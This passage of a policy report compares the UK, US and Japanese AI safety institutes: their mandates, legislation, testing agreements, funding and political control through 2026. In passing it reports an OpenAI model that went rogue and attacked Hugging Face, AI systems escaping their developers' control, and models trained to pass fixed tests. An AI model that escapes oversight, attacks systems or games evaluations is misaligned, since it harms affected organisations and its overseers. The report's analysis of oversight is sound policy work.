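The amendment followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and describes its purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing a recurrence. The government planned to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers granted by an act. The changes to the bill would also limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland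 and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article of 24 October, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly, as allowing the government to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On this reading, the government could inspect a company, test its systems and require it to test its own models, and politicians could impose sanctions if it refused. Smith also thought a developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model. This could happen even if the customer had built its own product on an open model that the developer no longer controlled.

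The two accounts can be reconciled, because one describes the clause's purpose and the other describes its powers. A clause with a modest aim can still require wide powers. For example, an investigator trying to find out why an agent had broken into a hospital network might well need to inspect the developer's records and test the model.

The clause's worldwide reach is also less surprising than Smith makes it sound. As Smith points out, the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) If the clause applied only to British companies, it would miss nearly all the models that British hospitals and power companies use.

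The supplier route is probably narrower than Smith fears. Under the bill as the government introduced it in November 2025, a supplier with an important customer becomes critical only if a regulator designates it, after judging that disruption to the supplier could have a significant effect on essential services. A hospital that used a chatbot to draft letters would be a weak basis for designating the chatbot's developer, while a power company that let a model balance its grid would be a much stronger one.

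Smith's argument about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Companies can comment again in the later consultation, but Parliament will not have the same control, because MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole. If most of the detail is left to secondary legislation, the clause could lead to either narrow or sweeping rules.

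Smith also warned that regulation could delay British access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the US. Those delays predate the clause, so they aren't evidence of its effect, but they do show that developers are sometimes willing to release models later in Britain.

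For the institute, the amendment is a much smaller change than the plan Labour dropped. The earlier bill would have applied directly to developers before they released their models, and made the institute the tester. The new clause belongs to a law about essential services and, in Smith's account, gives its powers to the government, while sector regulators such as Ofgem, the energy regulator, enforce much of the rest of the regime. The institute could advise them and might carry out tests for them, but its announced role is to help plan for incidents. Pre-deployment testing would remain voluntary, and it is hard to see how the supplier route would reach a model still in development, since no hospital or power company is using it yet.

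None of this was law at the end of November 2026. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office wrote that the government "will pass" the bill, and promised another amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should also cover its own services. After the bill passes, ministers will still have to consult on the AI rules and write them before developers have to comply.

### The directors' letter of 29 November

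The institute's most prominent act of 2026 was the written advice its directors sent to Burnham on 29 November. The next day, Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

In the first passage, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the trend would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they concluded, again noting the uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

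Between the two quotations, Prime Minister Burnham made a stronger claim, that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own. The error matters because the institute's influence depends on its reputation for careful evidence. The directors had described a possibility and stressed how little they knew about it, but within a day the press credited them with a firmer statement.

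Both passages are about the technology, and the directors do not ask for powers or a different role in either. In writing the letter, they were nonetheless doing what the 2023 mandate had asked of the institute. The founding paper had suggested that evaluations might track the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones, because this could lead to rapid advances. Three years later the directors warned the Prime Minister about that possibility. Burnham gave Sunak credit for founding the institute and called it "a global asset".

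Burnham responded by giving the institute more to do. It would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and make its expertise available to other countries as well as to AI companies. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

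Burnham told the committee that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and that those experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. This is one of the four principles that Burnham set out for an international agreement, and it could change the institute's position considerably. The institute is an obvious candidate for the work, but the principle does not specify who the experts would be or whether a company could turn them away. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had published its own report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked whether developers would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from conversations with the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention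 was needed.

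## How has the US changed its institute's role since 2023?

The US institute has had three names since November 2023, and Congress has not written any of them into law. Its core work, testing advanced models that developers hand over voluntarily, has continued under all three. The Trump administration gave it promotional tasks in June 2025 and a year later stopped it from publishing its model reports. By November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

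### A tester inside a standards agency

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department, and directed NIST to write guidelines for such tests. Two days later the department announced the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST.

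NIST is a non-regulatory agency that develops ways to measure things, from mass to the strength of encryption, and publishes standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. A company can show NIST a weakness in its product without risking a fine from the agency, so NIST was well suited to host a body that needed developers' trust.

But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", according to Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute was therefore in a department that promotes business well before it had a promotional task of its own. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the energy, war or state department because of the Commerce Department's commercial purpose.

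In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Although no law required them to, both companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks and, together with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements to the companies.

These voluntary agreements lasted longer than the compulsory reports. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he repealed Biden's order, which ended the reporting duty. He then issued his own order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which Executive Gov gave as the background to the institute's first change of name. The testing agreements did not depend on Biden's order, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with the institute in 2026. Trump could end the reporting duty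 without Congress because Biden had created it that way, so this case doesn't show that voluntary arrangements generally last longer.

### Lutnick's list of tasks

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits. The institute had never had the power to censor or regulate.

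The statement served as the institute's new mandate. The table sorts its tasks into oversight (finding or reducing dangers in AI systems) and promotion (helping American companies).

| Task in the June 2025 statement | Oversight or promotion | Did the institute do it before? |
|---|---|---|
| Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Both | Yes, in part, through its testing agreements |
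| Help write security guidelines and voluntary standards | Both | Yes |
| Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Oversight | Yes |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Both | Model testing yes; tracking the competition was new |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Oversight of foreign developers | A new emphasis |
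| Develop test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies | Oversight | Yes |
| Resist burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards | Promotion | No |

The institute's role as contact point helps both developers and the institute. A developer that finds its new model can help design a toxin would rather call one office than five, and the institute learns of the danger early. But the role also makes developers something like the institute's clients, and the institute may find it harder to give bad news to companies it exists to help.

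Voluntary standards also serve both safety and exports. For example, a shared method for testing whether an AI agent leaks passwords helps make agents safer and helps American companies reassure foreign buyers.

The statement directed the institute to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could have discouraged work on loss of control, because the evidence for that risk in 2025 still came mostly from laboratory experiments and forecasts. That concern became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack at a House hearing that week as evidence that the institute's mission was urgent, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources,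 OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The work on foreign systems is harder to classify because it can serve both safety and promotion. If the institute finds a backdoor in a Chinese model, the finding can protect an American hospital that was about to install the model, but an American competitor can also use it in sales material. The statement asks for assessments of American systems too, but it mentions backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in the task concerning adversaries' systems. A director short of staff could reasonably read this as a hint to examine adversaries' systems first.

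The last task is the only purely promotional one and the clearest break with the original institute. Suppose a foreign government proposed requiring developers to test whether their models help with chemical weapons, and the institute's own testers had just found an American model that did. The testers would have evidence in favour of the foreign rule, but their mandate would require them to guard against it if their superiors judged it burdensome. The statement does not specify who makes that judgement or whether the test results should count.

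FedScoop wrote at the time that the institute's primary role appeared to be "more or less the same". That was a fair description of the testing work, which kept its voluntary agreements, its specialists and its place in NIST. Developers were still willing to work with the institute under its new mandate, and by May 2026 it had also made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. But that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these three agreements, and according to Transformer it gave no explanation.

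### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

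One reasonable objection to putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic and its competitors is that the director might favour old colleagues, or seem to. The usual remedy is for the director to stay out of decisions about the former employer. An institute that refused to hire anyone who had worked for an AI company would lose many of the people able to do the work, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once worked at OpenAI. A quarrel between the White House and one developer is a different reason for excluding such a director, and a worrying one because the institute has to test that developer's models impartially.

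Chris Fall took over the institute and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the institute's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In April, the White House also seems to have first gained a share in running the institute. At about that time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October. If the report is right, the White House had been helping to manage the institute for six months before the public heard of plans to move the institute's officials there.

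### The executive order of June 2026

The administration's first attempt at a review of frontier models failed in May. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft, which Politico published the next day, would have given the government 90 days with a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant who attributes the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

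Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
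- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the government one day, or none, and still comply with the order.

The order also counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, an earlier date than many readers assumed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the window as the 30 days before the wider release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and security firms on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The order does not specify what access the government would have in September, so the developer and the officials would have to agree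 on it.

The order covers a model only if it is sufficiently capable of carrying out or assisting cyberattacks. It calls for a classified set of tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model qualifies. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the framework, although biological risk is one of the institute's main subjects.

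The order gave most of the authority to agencies other than the institute. The treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles signals intelligence) and the federal cyber security agency CISA lead the work. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the institute. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, concluded that it moved the NSA and the Treasury into "central oversight roles".

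This is defensible as a division of labour, because Lutnick's statement had given the institute the unclassified evaluations and the NSA is better placed to run classified tests of hacking ability. But according to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work the institute was already doing.

Trump's order was weaker than the safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier, though PPC Land presented it as a revival of that review. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their test results, whereas Trump's asked them to cooperate and stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump's order was still a considerable change for an administration that had presented oversight mainly as an obstacle to American companies,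 and it showed that the White House wanted to see the most capable models early.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. The institute could continue testing models and sharing results inside government.

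The officials explained that the pause would last while the administration put the new order into effect. The instruction also came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Both considerations have some merit. An agency about to join a new testing system might sensibly wait to learn which results it may publish, and attackers could learn from a careless report which model to use and for what. But testers can leave out the dangerous details, and the UK institute published its findings on Mythos within a week of the model's announcement.

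The first reason has also weakened. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, yet an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November found that the institute was still not publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. By then OpenAI had called for the institute to have more money and support, so the pressure to keep it quiet did not obviously come from the companies it tests.

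In his statement, Lutnick told the institute to lead evaluations but did not mention making the results public, so the officials did not have to amend its mandate to stop it from publishing them.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Developers' cooperation under the June order was voluntary, but the Commerce Department also used compulsion in mid-2026, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

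An export control bars a company from sending a product or technology abroad without a licence. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US can also count as an export. A company that runs a model for customers over the internet may struggle to determine each user's location and nationality, so such a control can in effect force the company to switch the model off. Transformer describes the decision as a move to "block" the models, and reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

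Fall was reportedly briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and the institute seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But Politico named others as weighing in when the White House first responded to Mythos: Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, and three White House aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

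Politics also shaped the reversal. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to the models. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser to the president, kept pushing for terms more favorable to industry and closer to Sacks's views. Transformer calls the process "a war of influence" among people the president listened to, and judges that the institute's evaluations made little difference to the outcome.

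Anthropic was therefore dealing with two loosely connected parts of the same department, one with legal power over it and one that understood its models. Lutnick's statement had made the institute the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but Anthropic needed Bessent and Wiles to get its models back.

This is limited evidence, because Transformer's article argues for a stronger institute and relies largely on unnamed sources and on who attended which meetings. An official who missed a meeting may still have written the briefing that everyone there had read. Since an evaluator isn't supposed to make the decision, the better criticism is that nobody had to consider the institute's findings or explain a decision that went against them. Congress could require a written technical assessment before a control like this takes effect, and the institute could supply it without becoming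 a regulator.

The episode also makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary. The June order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing but leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged. A developer deciding whether to offer the government its 30 days of access now knows that the department can use export law to block a model. This threat may improve cooperation for a while, but export law is a clumsy way to manage safety. It was designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, and a model that can break into hospital networks is just as dangerous in the hands of a criminal in the US.

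### An unpublished framework and a third name

The June order allowed 60 days for designing the framework, until the beginning of August, and the White House finalised the document that month. It had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The threshold for covered models was to be secret anyway, but without the framework outsiders also could not learn what developers had agreed to do or what part the institute would play. The institute apparently does have a part. Transformer reported over the summer that it was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and in October Reuters described it as playing a role in the administration's testing of frontier systems before deployment. If these reports are right, the institute had regained some of the responsibility that the June order seemed to give to others.

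In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The institute would be an obvious choice for this task because it already had testing agreements with several of them.

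The institute's third name followed from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the instruction applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other new material, while existing statutes and regulations keep the old term. The order's definition of the new term covers everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including simple software such as spam filters.

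NIST said it was updating its communications, and by 12 October Reuters was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name put innovation before standards, reversing the order in Lutnick's name for it. The institute's work did not change with its name. In late November, NIST's page for the institute still listed the tasks from June 2025.

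### Reporting to the White House

The change in who directs the institute matters more than the new name. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information. A White House official said they were moving because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, citing two former government officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

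Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials may soften or suppress findings that the technology industry would dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy that best serves the public. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

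The critics can point out that White House officials removed Burns and stopped the publication of model reports while the institute still answered to the Commerce Department, so its independence was limited even then. Cairncross, who helped give the order to stop publishing, is now one of the two officials its senior staff are to report to. The institute can still give its superiors honest findings in private, but it has lost most of its means of informing anyone else.

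Some evidence also supports the argument for greater influence. The White House decided what would happen to Mythos and Fable, while the institute, which reported to the Commerce Department, had only a minor part in the discussion. A tester who works for the people making such a decision has a better chance of correcting a false claim about a model before they act on it. Kratsios, the other official in the new arrangement, told Congress in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the government needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty".

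The money had not arrived by November. FedScoop reports that the institute received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, while it took on Lutnick's longer list of tasks and at least three more companies. The Associated Press put that annual sum at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, but a loan is a poor basis for hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere.

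The institute also had no permanent head, and Raman was still running both it and NIST. In October Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the US in the lead. A tester who found a serious flaw in an American model that November would have had no instruction to tell the public, and would have answered formally to a superior at NIST and informally to officials at the White House, with Clayton as coordinator.

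## How does Japan's institute combine safety with promotion?

The Japanese institute writes safety guidance for companies, which the government expects to make them more willing to use AI. The institute has no legal power over developers. Its early work had little to do with frontier models, but that began to change in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. In July the Cabinet decided that the institute should evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, but gave it no right to demand access to them.

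### An institute shared among ministries

Ten ministries and five public bodies founded the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, according to its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). By March 2026, twelve ministries and agencies were taking part, including those for defence and agriculture. The institute's secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the Digital Agency and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's main job is to help Japanese industry grow, and it once housed the country's nuclear safety regulator. The other four partner bodies do research: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and RIKEN, a large scientific institute.

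Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries, leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety. A steering committee chaired by Akiko Murakami, the institute's executive director, then decides on the institute's own projects. The institute's July 2026 slides also list Murakami as group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. An insurer mostly uses AI that others have built, so this job conflicts less with running the institute than a job at an AI developer would.

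In its March 2026 status report, the Japan AI Safety Institute describes three roles for itself. It will "assist the government" by researching AI safety, examining evaluation methods and developing standards. As "a hub for AI safety ...", it will collect what companies and universities know and get them to work together. It will also work with institutes abroad towards an international consensus. None of these roles involves giving orders to companies or requires the institute to test unreleased models.

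The status report describes the institute's "unique situation", in which AI products change every month or quarter, the subject ranges from computer security to copyright, and governments have no precedent for coordinating policy and technical work across borders. Governments have also organised themselves differently. The UK put policy and technical decisions together in one ministry, whereas in Japan the ministries issue directives and the institute studies how to carry them out.

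The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members handle information under different rules, and it admits that its layers of governance make a quick response difficult. If a developer offered a confidential look at a new model, staff might have to spend a week working out which participating bodies could see the results. But when the institute writes guidance on hospital robots, the health and industry ministries are already involved.

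### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 (Adnkronos, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, 2025). Part of the Act came into force when the government promulgated it on 4 June, and the rest followed on 1 September, so the date given for the law varies between accounts.

According to the institute's factsheet, Japan passed the law because it had been slow to develop and use AI and because many people were worried about the risks. The Act aims to improve people's lives and help the economy develop. It requires companies that use AI in their business to try to become more efficient and create new industries with it, and to cooperate with the government's measures. A duty to try to use a technology is unusual in a law that is also meant to deal with its dangers.

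The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and every cabinet minister belongs to. The headquarters prepares a Basic Plan for AI, which the Cabinet adopts. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, and the headquarters approved the first on 19 December 2025. The guidelines are soft law, meaning they set out what companies should do but carry no penalties for those that don't.

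Article 16 of the Act comes closest to oversight. It directs the government to study AI trends and cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and then to give companies guidance and advice. Suppose criminals were using a video generator to impersonate bank staff and defraud customers. Officials could investigate under Article 16, with technical help from the institute, and advise the company behind the generator to add a safeguard. If the company refused, the Act would not let officials fine it or order it to comply.

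They might still be able to use other laws. The police could pursue the fraudsters under criminal law, and Japan has binding rules on personal data, copyright and large online platforms. But those laws mostly deal with particular harms, and none requires a developer to show that a powerful model is safe before releasing it.

The AI Promotion Act does not name the institute. The IPA, which houses the institute, has its own statute, but the institute is based only on an agreement among ministries, so the government could merge it with another body or close it without amending the Act. The institute is included in the Basic Plan, which the Cabinet intends to revise every year. This gives it high-level backing for as long as successive cabinets choose to renew it.

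### From trust to adoption

The Japanese Cabinet Office's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, dated 23 December 2025, explains why a government that wants to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" should pay for safety work. The Cabinet saw that Japanese people and companies made little use of AI, and that investment had fallen behind even some smaller economies. It thought low use weakened development, because companies that don't use AI don't collect the data and experience they need to build it. It also thought the public was anxious about risks such as wrong answers, discrimination and cyberattacks. The Cabinet expected that if the government identified and dealt with those risks quickly, people would be readier to try AI, and the extra use would lead to more development.

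It is plausible that safety guidance would increase AI adoption by reducing fear, and a safety institute is a natural source of such guidance. A hospital manager who cannot check an AI product has good reason not to buy it. But the Cabinet did not estimate how much of Japan's low use of AI was due to fear rather than old software, a lack of skills or satisfaction with existing methods. If fear is a small part of the problem, even excellent safety guidance will do little to increase adoption.

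Making AI safe is also different from making people feel that it is safe. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (内閣府, 2026), an April discussion draft from the Cabinet Office, shows that this difference came up in working groups that advised the government on revising the plan. One member advised care with the idea of "dispelling" anxiety about AI, and thought the government should tell people accurately where the risks were and let them decide. An institute that followed this advice would sometimes have to publish findings that discouraged people from using AI, and those findings would be as useful as the reassuring ones.

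The draft proposed that the institute's mission be to have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Two of its three aims are promotional. The institute would help spread good products that use trustworthy AI, and would use international standards to speed up innovation and make Japan's AI industry more competitive. The other aim is to prevent events that endanger lives, property or national security. The draft makes promotion the purpose of the whole institute and safety one of the means, whereas US Commerce Secretary Lutnick added promotional tasks to an existing testing body.

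### What the institute does for companies

A hospital that wants to introduce an AI system to summarise patients' records could start with the institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which sets out what to check, such as whether the system leaks personal data or treats some patients unfairly. A March 2025 revision added material on systems that handle images and other media as well as text. The hospital's technical staff could then use the institute's guide on red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an enemy would. The institute tried the method on a prototype and added the detailed procedures and reports from that trial to the guide.

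Many companies struggled to turn these guides into tests because doing so took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free evaluation tool with its source code and test data. The hospital's software supplier could run the standard tests and then write its own, such as one that checks whether the system confuses two drugs with similar names. The institute also publishes a guidebook on data quality. In January 2026 it added a guide to handling incidents, which assumes that some AI systems will fail and focuses on limiting the damage.

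The institute develops much of this material with the companies that will use it. About ten AI businesses joined a task force in October 2025 to suggest improvements to the evaluation tool. A larger working group of more than 30 organisations has four branches, which cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). The members choose practical cases, test them and report the results. The robotics branch had a promotional video at the International Robot Exhibition.

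Some of the institute's work is business advice. A guide for chief AI officers, published in March 2026, is meant to help companies balance the return on their AI investments against legal and other risks. The institute's staff also hold posts on the committees that write international AI standards, and a related study of certification had "the goal of formulating a winning scenario for Japan". Japanese robot makers that meet an international safety standard early will find it easier to sell abroad, and their customers will get safer robots.

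For this kind of work, safety and promotion mostly fit together. A hospital that finds a data leak during testing can fix it, and will probably be more confident about using the system afterwards. The two aims conflict when the tests show the hospital should not use the system at all. Because the guides are voluntary, a hospital that has already paid for the system can skip a test it expects the system to fail, and the institute may never find out.

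### Staff numbers and the British benchmark

In the December 2025 plan, the Cabinet promised to expand the institute "immediately" to about twice its current staff, which would mean growing from about 30 people to about 60. It named the UK institute as its benchmark and noted that the British had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million, but it promised no increase beyond the doubling.

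At the end of March 2026 the institute still reported only about 30 staff, some of them part-time. It attributed its hiring difficulties to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and to civil service rules that limit what it can offer them. A member of the government's working group added that companies that train AI specialists lose them to employers who pay more, and suggested building a proper career path. In July the Cabinet again called for more technical staff, but this time gave no number.

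### Moving towards frontier models

The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. In its status report five months later, it noted that the British and American institutes were working with companies to evaluate models and that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. The memorandum had evidently not yet led to regular testing of Anthropic's models.

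The Cabinet Office's April draft proposed using such memoranda for that purpose. The institute would build a proper evaluation facility with the IPA, NICT and other partners, and use it to test new products from companies that had signed a memorandum. Testing would start with language models and move on to AI agents and robots. It would look for ways people could misuse a model to do serious harm. The institute would also give the authorities technical information to help keep high-risk AI products off the market, but it would not make that decision itself.

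One member of the working group questioned whether the institute should deal with national security, and thought it should stick to technical support. Others doubted that it could do everything people expected of it with its existing resources. The institute had spent its first two years mainly on helping businesses, and the same few dozen people would now have to reassure the public and test frontier models as well.

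The Cabinet adopted a second Basic Plan on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the early revision to rapid advances in AI, including the launch of Mythos. Under the plan, the institute's tasks include "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter threats to national security (Cabinet Office, 2026, English translation). They also include assessing models' hacking ability and collecting reports of AI flaws and incidents from around the world. The Cabinet wanted a way to ensure that ministries improve their rules and guidelines in response to evaluation results, which matters because the institute can't act on the results itself.

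The July slides suggest that the institute was already reorganising for this. In March its secretariat had six teams, including one for promoting AI use and another for standards. The slides list only three: planning, security, and evaluation and research.

Japan might also adopt firmer rules. In the second plan, the government commits to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act to address more serious risks from frontier models, but doesn't specify whether the review should lead to compulsory testing. Other reforms are meant to make AI easier to use. A week before the Cabinet adopted the plan, the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal framework for AI. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reports that ministers saw an urgent need to redesign work around AI as the population declines. Given that motive, the overhaul could remove as many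 obligations as it adds.

In October, the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, where 30 people spent two days on subjects such as model evaluation, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026). A week later, NICT announced a project with two Japanese companies, the AI developer Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet. The three partners want to build a system that keeps checking generative AI with a changing set of borderline questions, and to have it running in the next financial year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). Changing the questions should make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test.

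### Does the arrangement suit Japan?

Japan has good reasons to concentrate on how companies use AI. American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, and a member of the working group on investment thought Japan was unlikely to win by competing directly with countries that were years ahead and had vastly larger budgets. The government prefers to back specialised systems and robots, for which Japanese factories and hospitals have useful data. Many of the failures that Japan can prevent will therefore happen when companies adapt foreign models to particular jobs, and a guide to testing the finished systems can help.

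Caution also has drawbacks in a country short of workers. If a care home can't find night staff, a monitoring system that occasionally makes mistakes may be safer than having nobody awake. An institute that understood only the dangers of such a system could give the home bad advice. Guidelines are also easier to correct than statutes. The government's AI guidelines for business, which the institute helps METI maintain, first appeared in April 2024 and had reached version 1.2 by March 2026.

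This reasoning is much weaker for dangers that come from the foreign model itself. The hospital can follow every guide and still be attacked by criminals using a frontier model that the hospital never bought. To warn it in time, the institute would need to examine that model before its release, and it cannot make an American developer agree to this. Japan also has few alternatives. Tasuku Kashiwamura of the Daiichi Life Research Institute, in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed in the United States*, says that Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI used in cyber defence. He recommends preparing for the risks by using open-source models, among other measures.

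Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best evidence for this criticism. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Japanese institute less than six months before it announced the model, yet it gave access to the UK institute and not to the Japanese one. A memorandum may make it easier for an institute to request access to a model, but the developer still decides whether to grant it.

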